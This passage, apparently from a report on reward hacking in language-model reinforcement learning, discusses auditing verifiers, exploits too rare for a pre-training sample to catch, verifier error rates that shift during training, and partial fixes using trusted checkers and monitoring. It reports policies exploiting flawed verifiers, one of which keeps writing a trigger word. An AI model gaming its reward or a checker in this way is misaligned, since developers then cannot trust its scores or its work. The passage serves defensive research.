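A similar audit seems possible for scalar models, although they have no false positive rate. GRPO reinforces any answer that scores above its group's average, so a developer could multiply a pattern's frequency by the share of answers containing it that score above that average. No one appears to have tested this.

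An audit before training can also miss rare patterns. If a policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 4,000 has only a 33% chance of containing it. A training run of 300 steps with 256 answers each produces 76,800 answers, which will almost certainly contain the exploit several times. A verifier's error rates also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They therefore recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward.

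Using a trusted checker for some of the rewards gives partial protection. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using the faultless program on every tenth step made a permanent stall temporary. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept writing the trigger word. Monitoring takes fewer resources, and developers can at least use it to decide when to stop training. In the rubric experiments with planted biases, an auditing agent that had no access to the judge flagged all six hacked runs.
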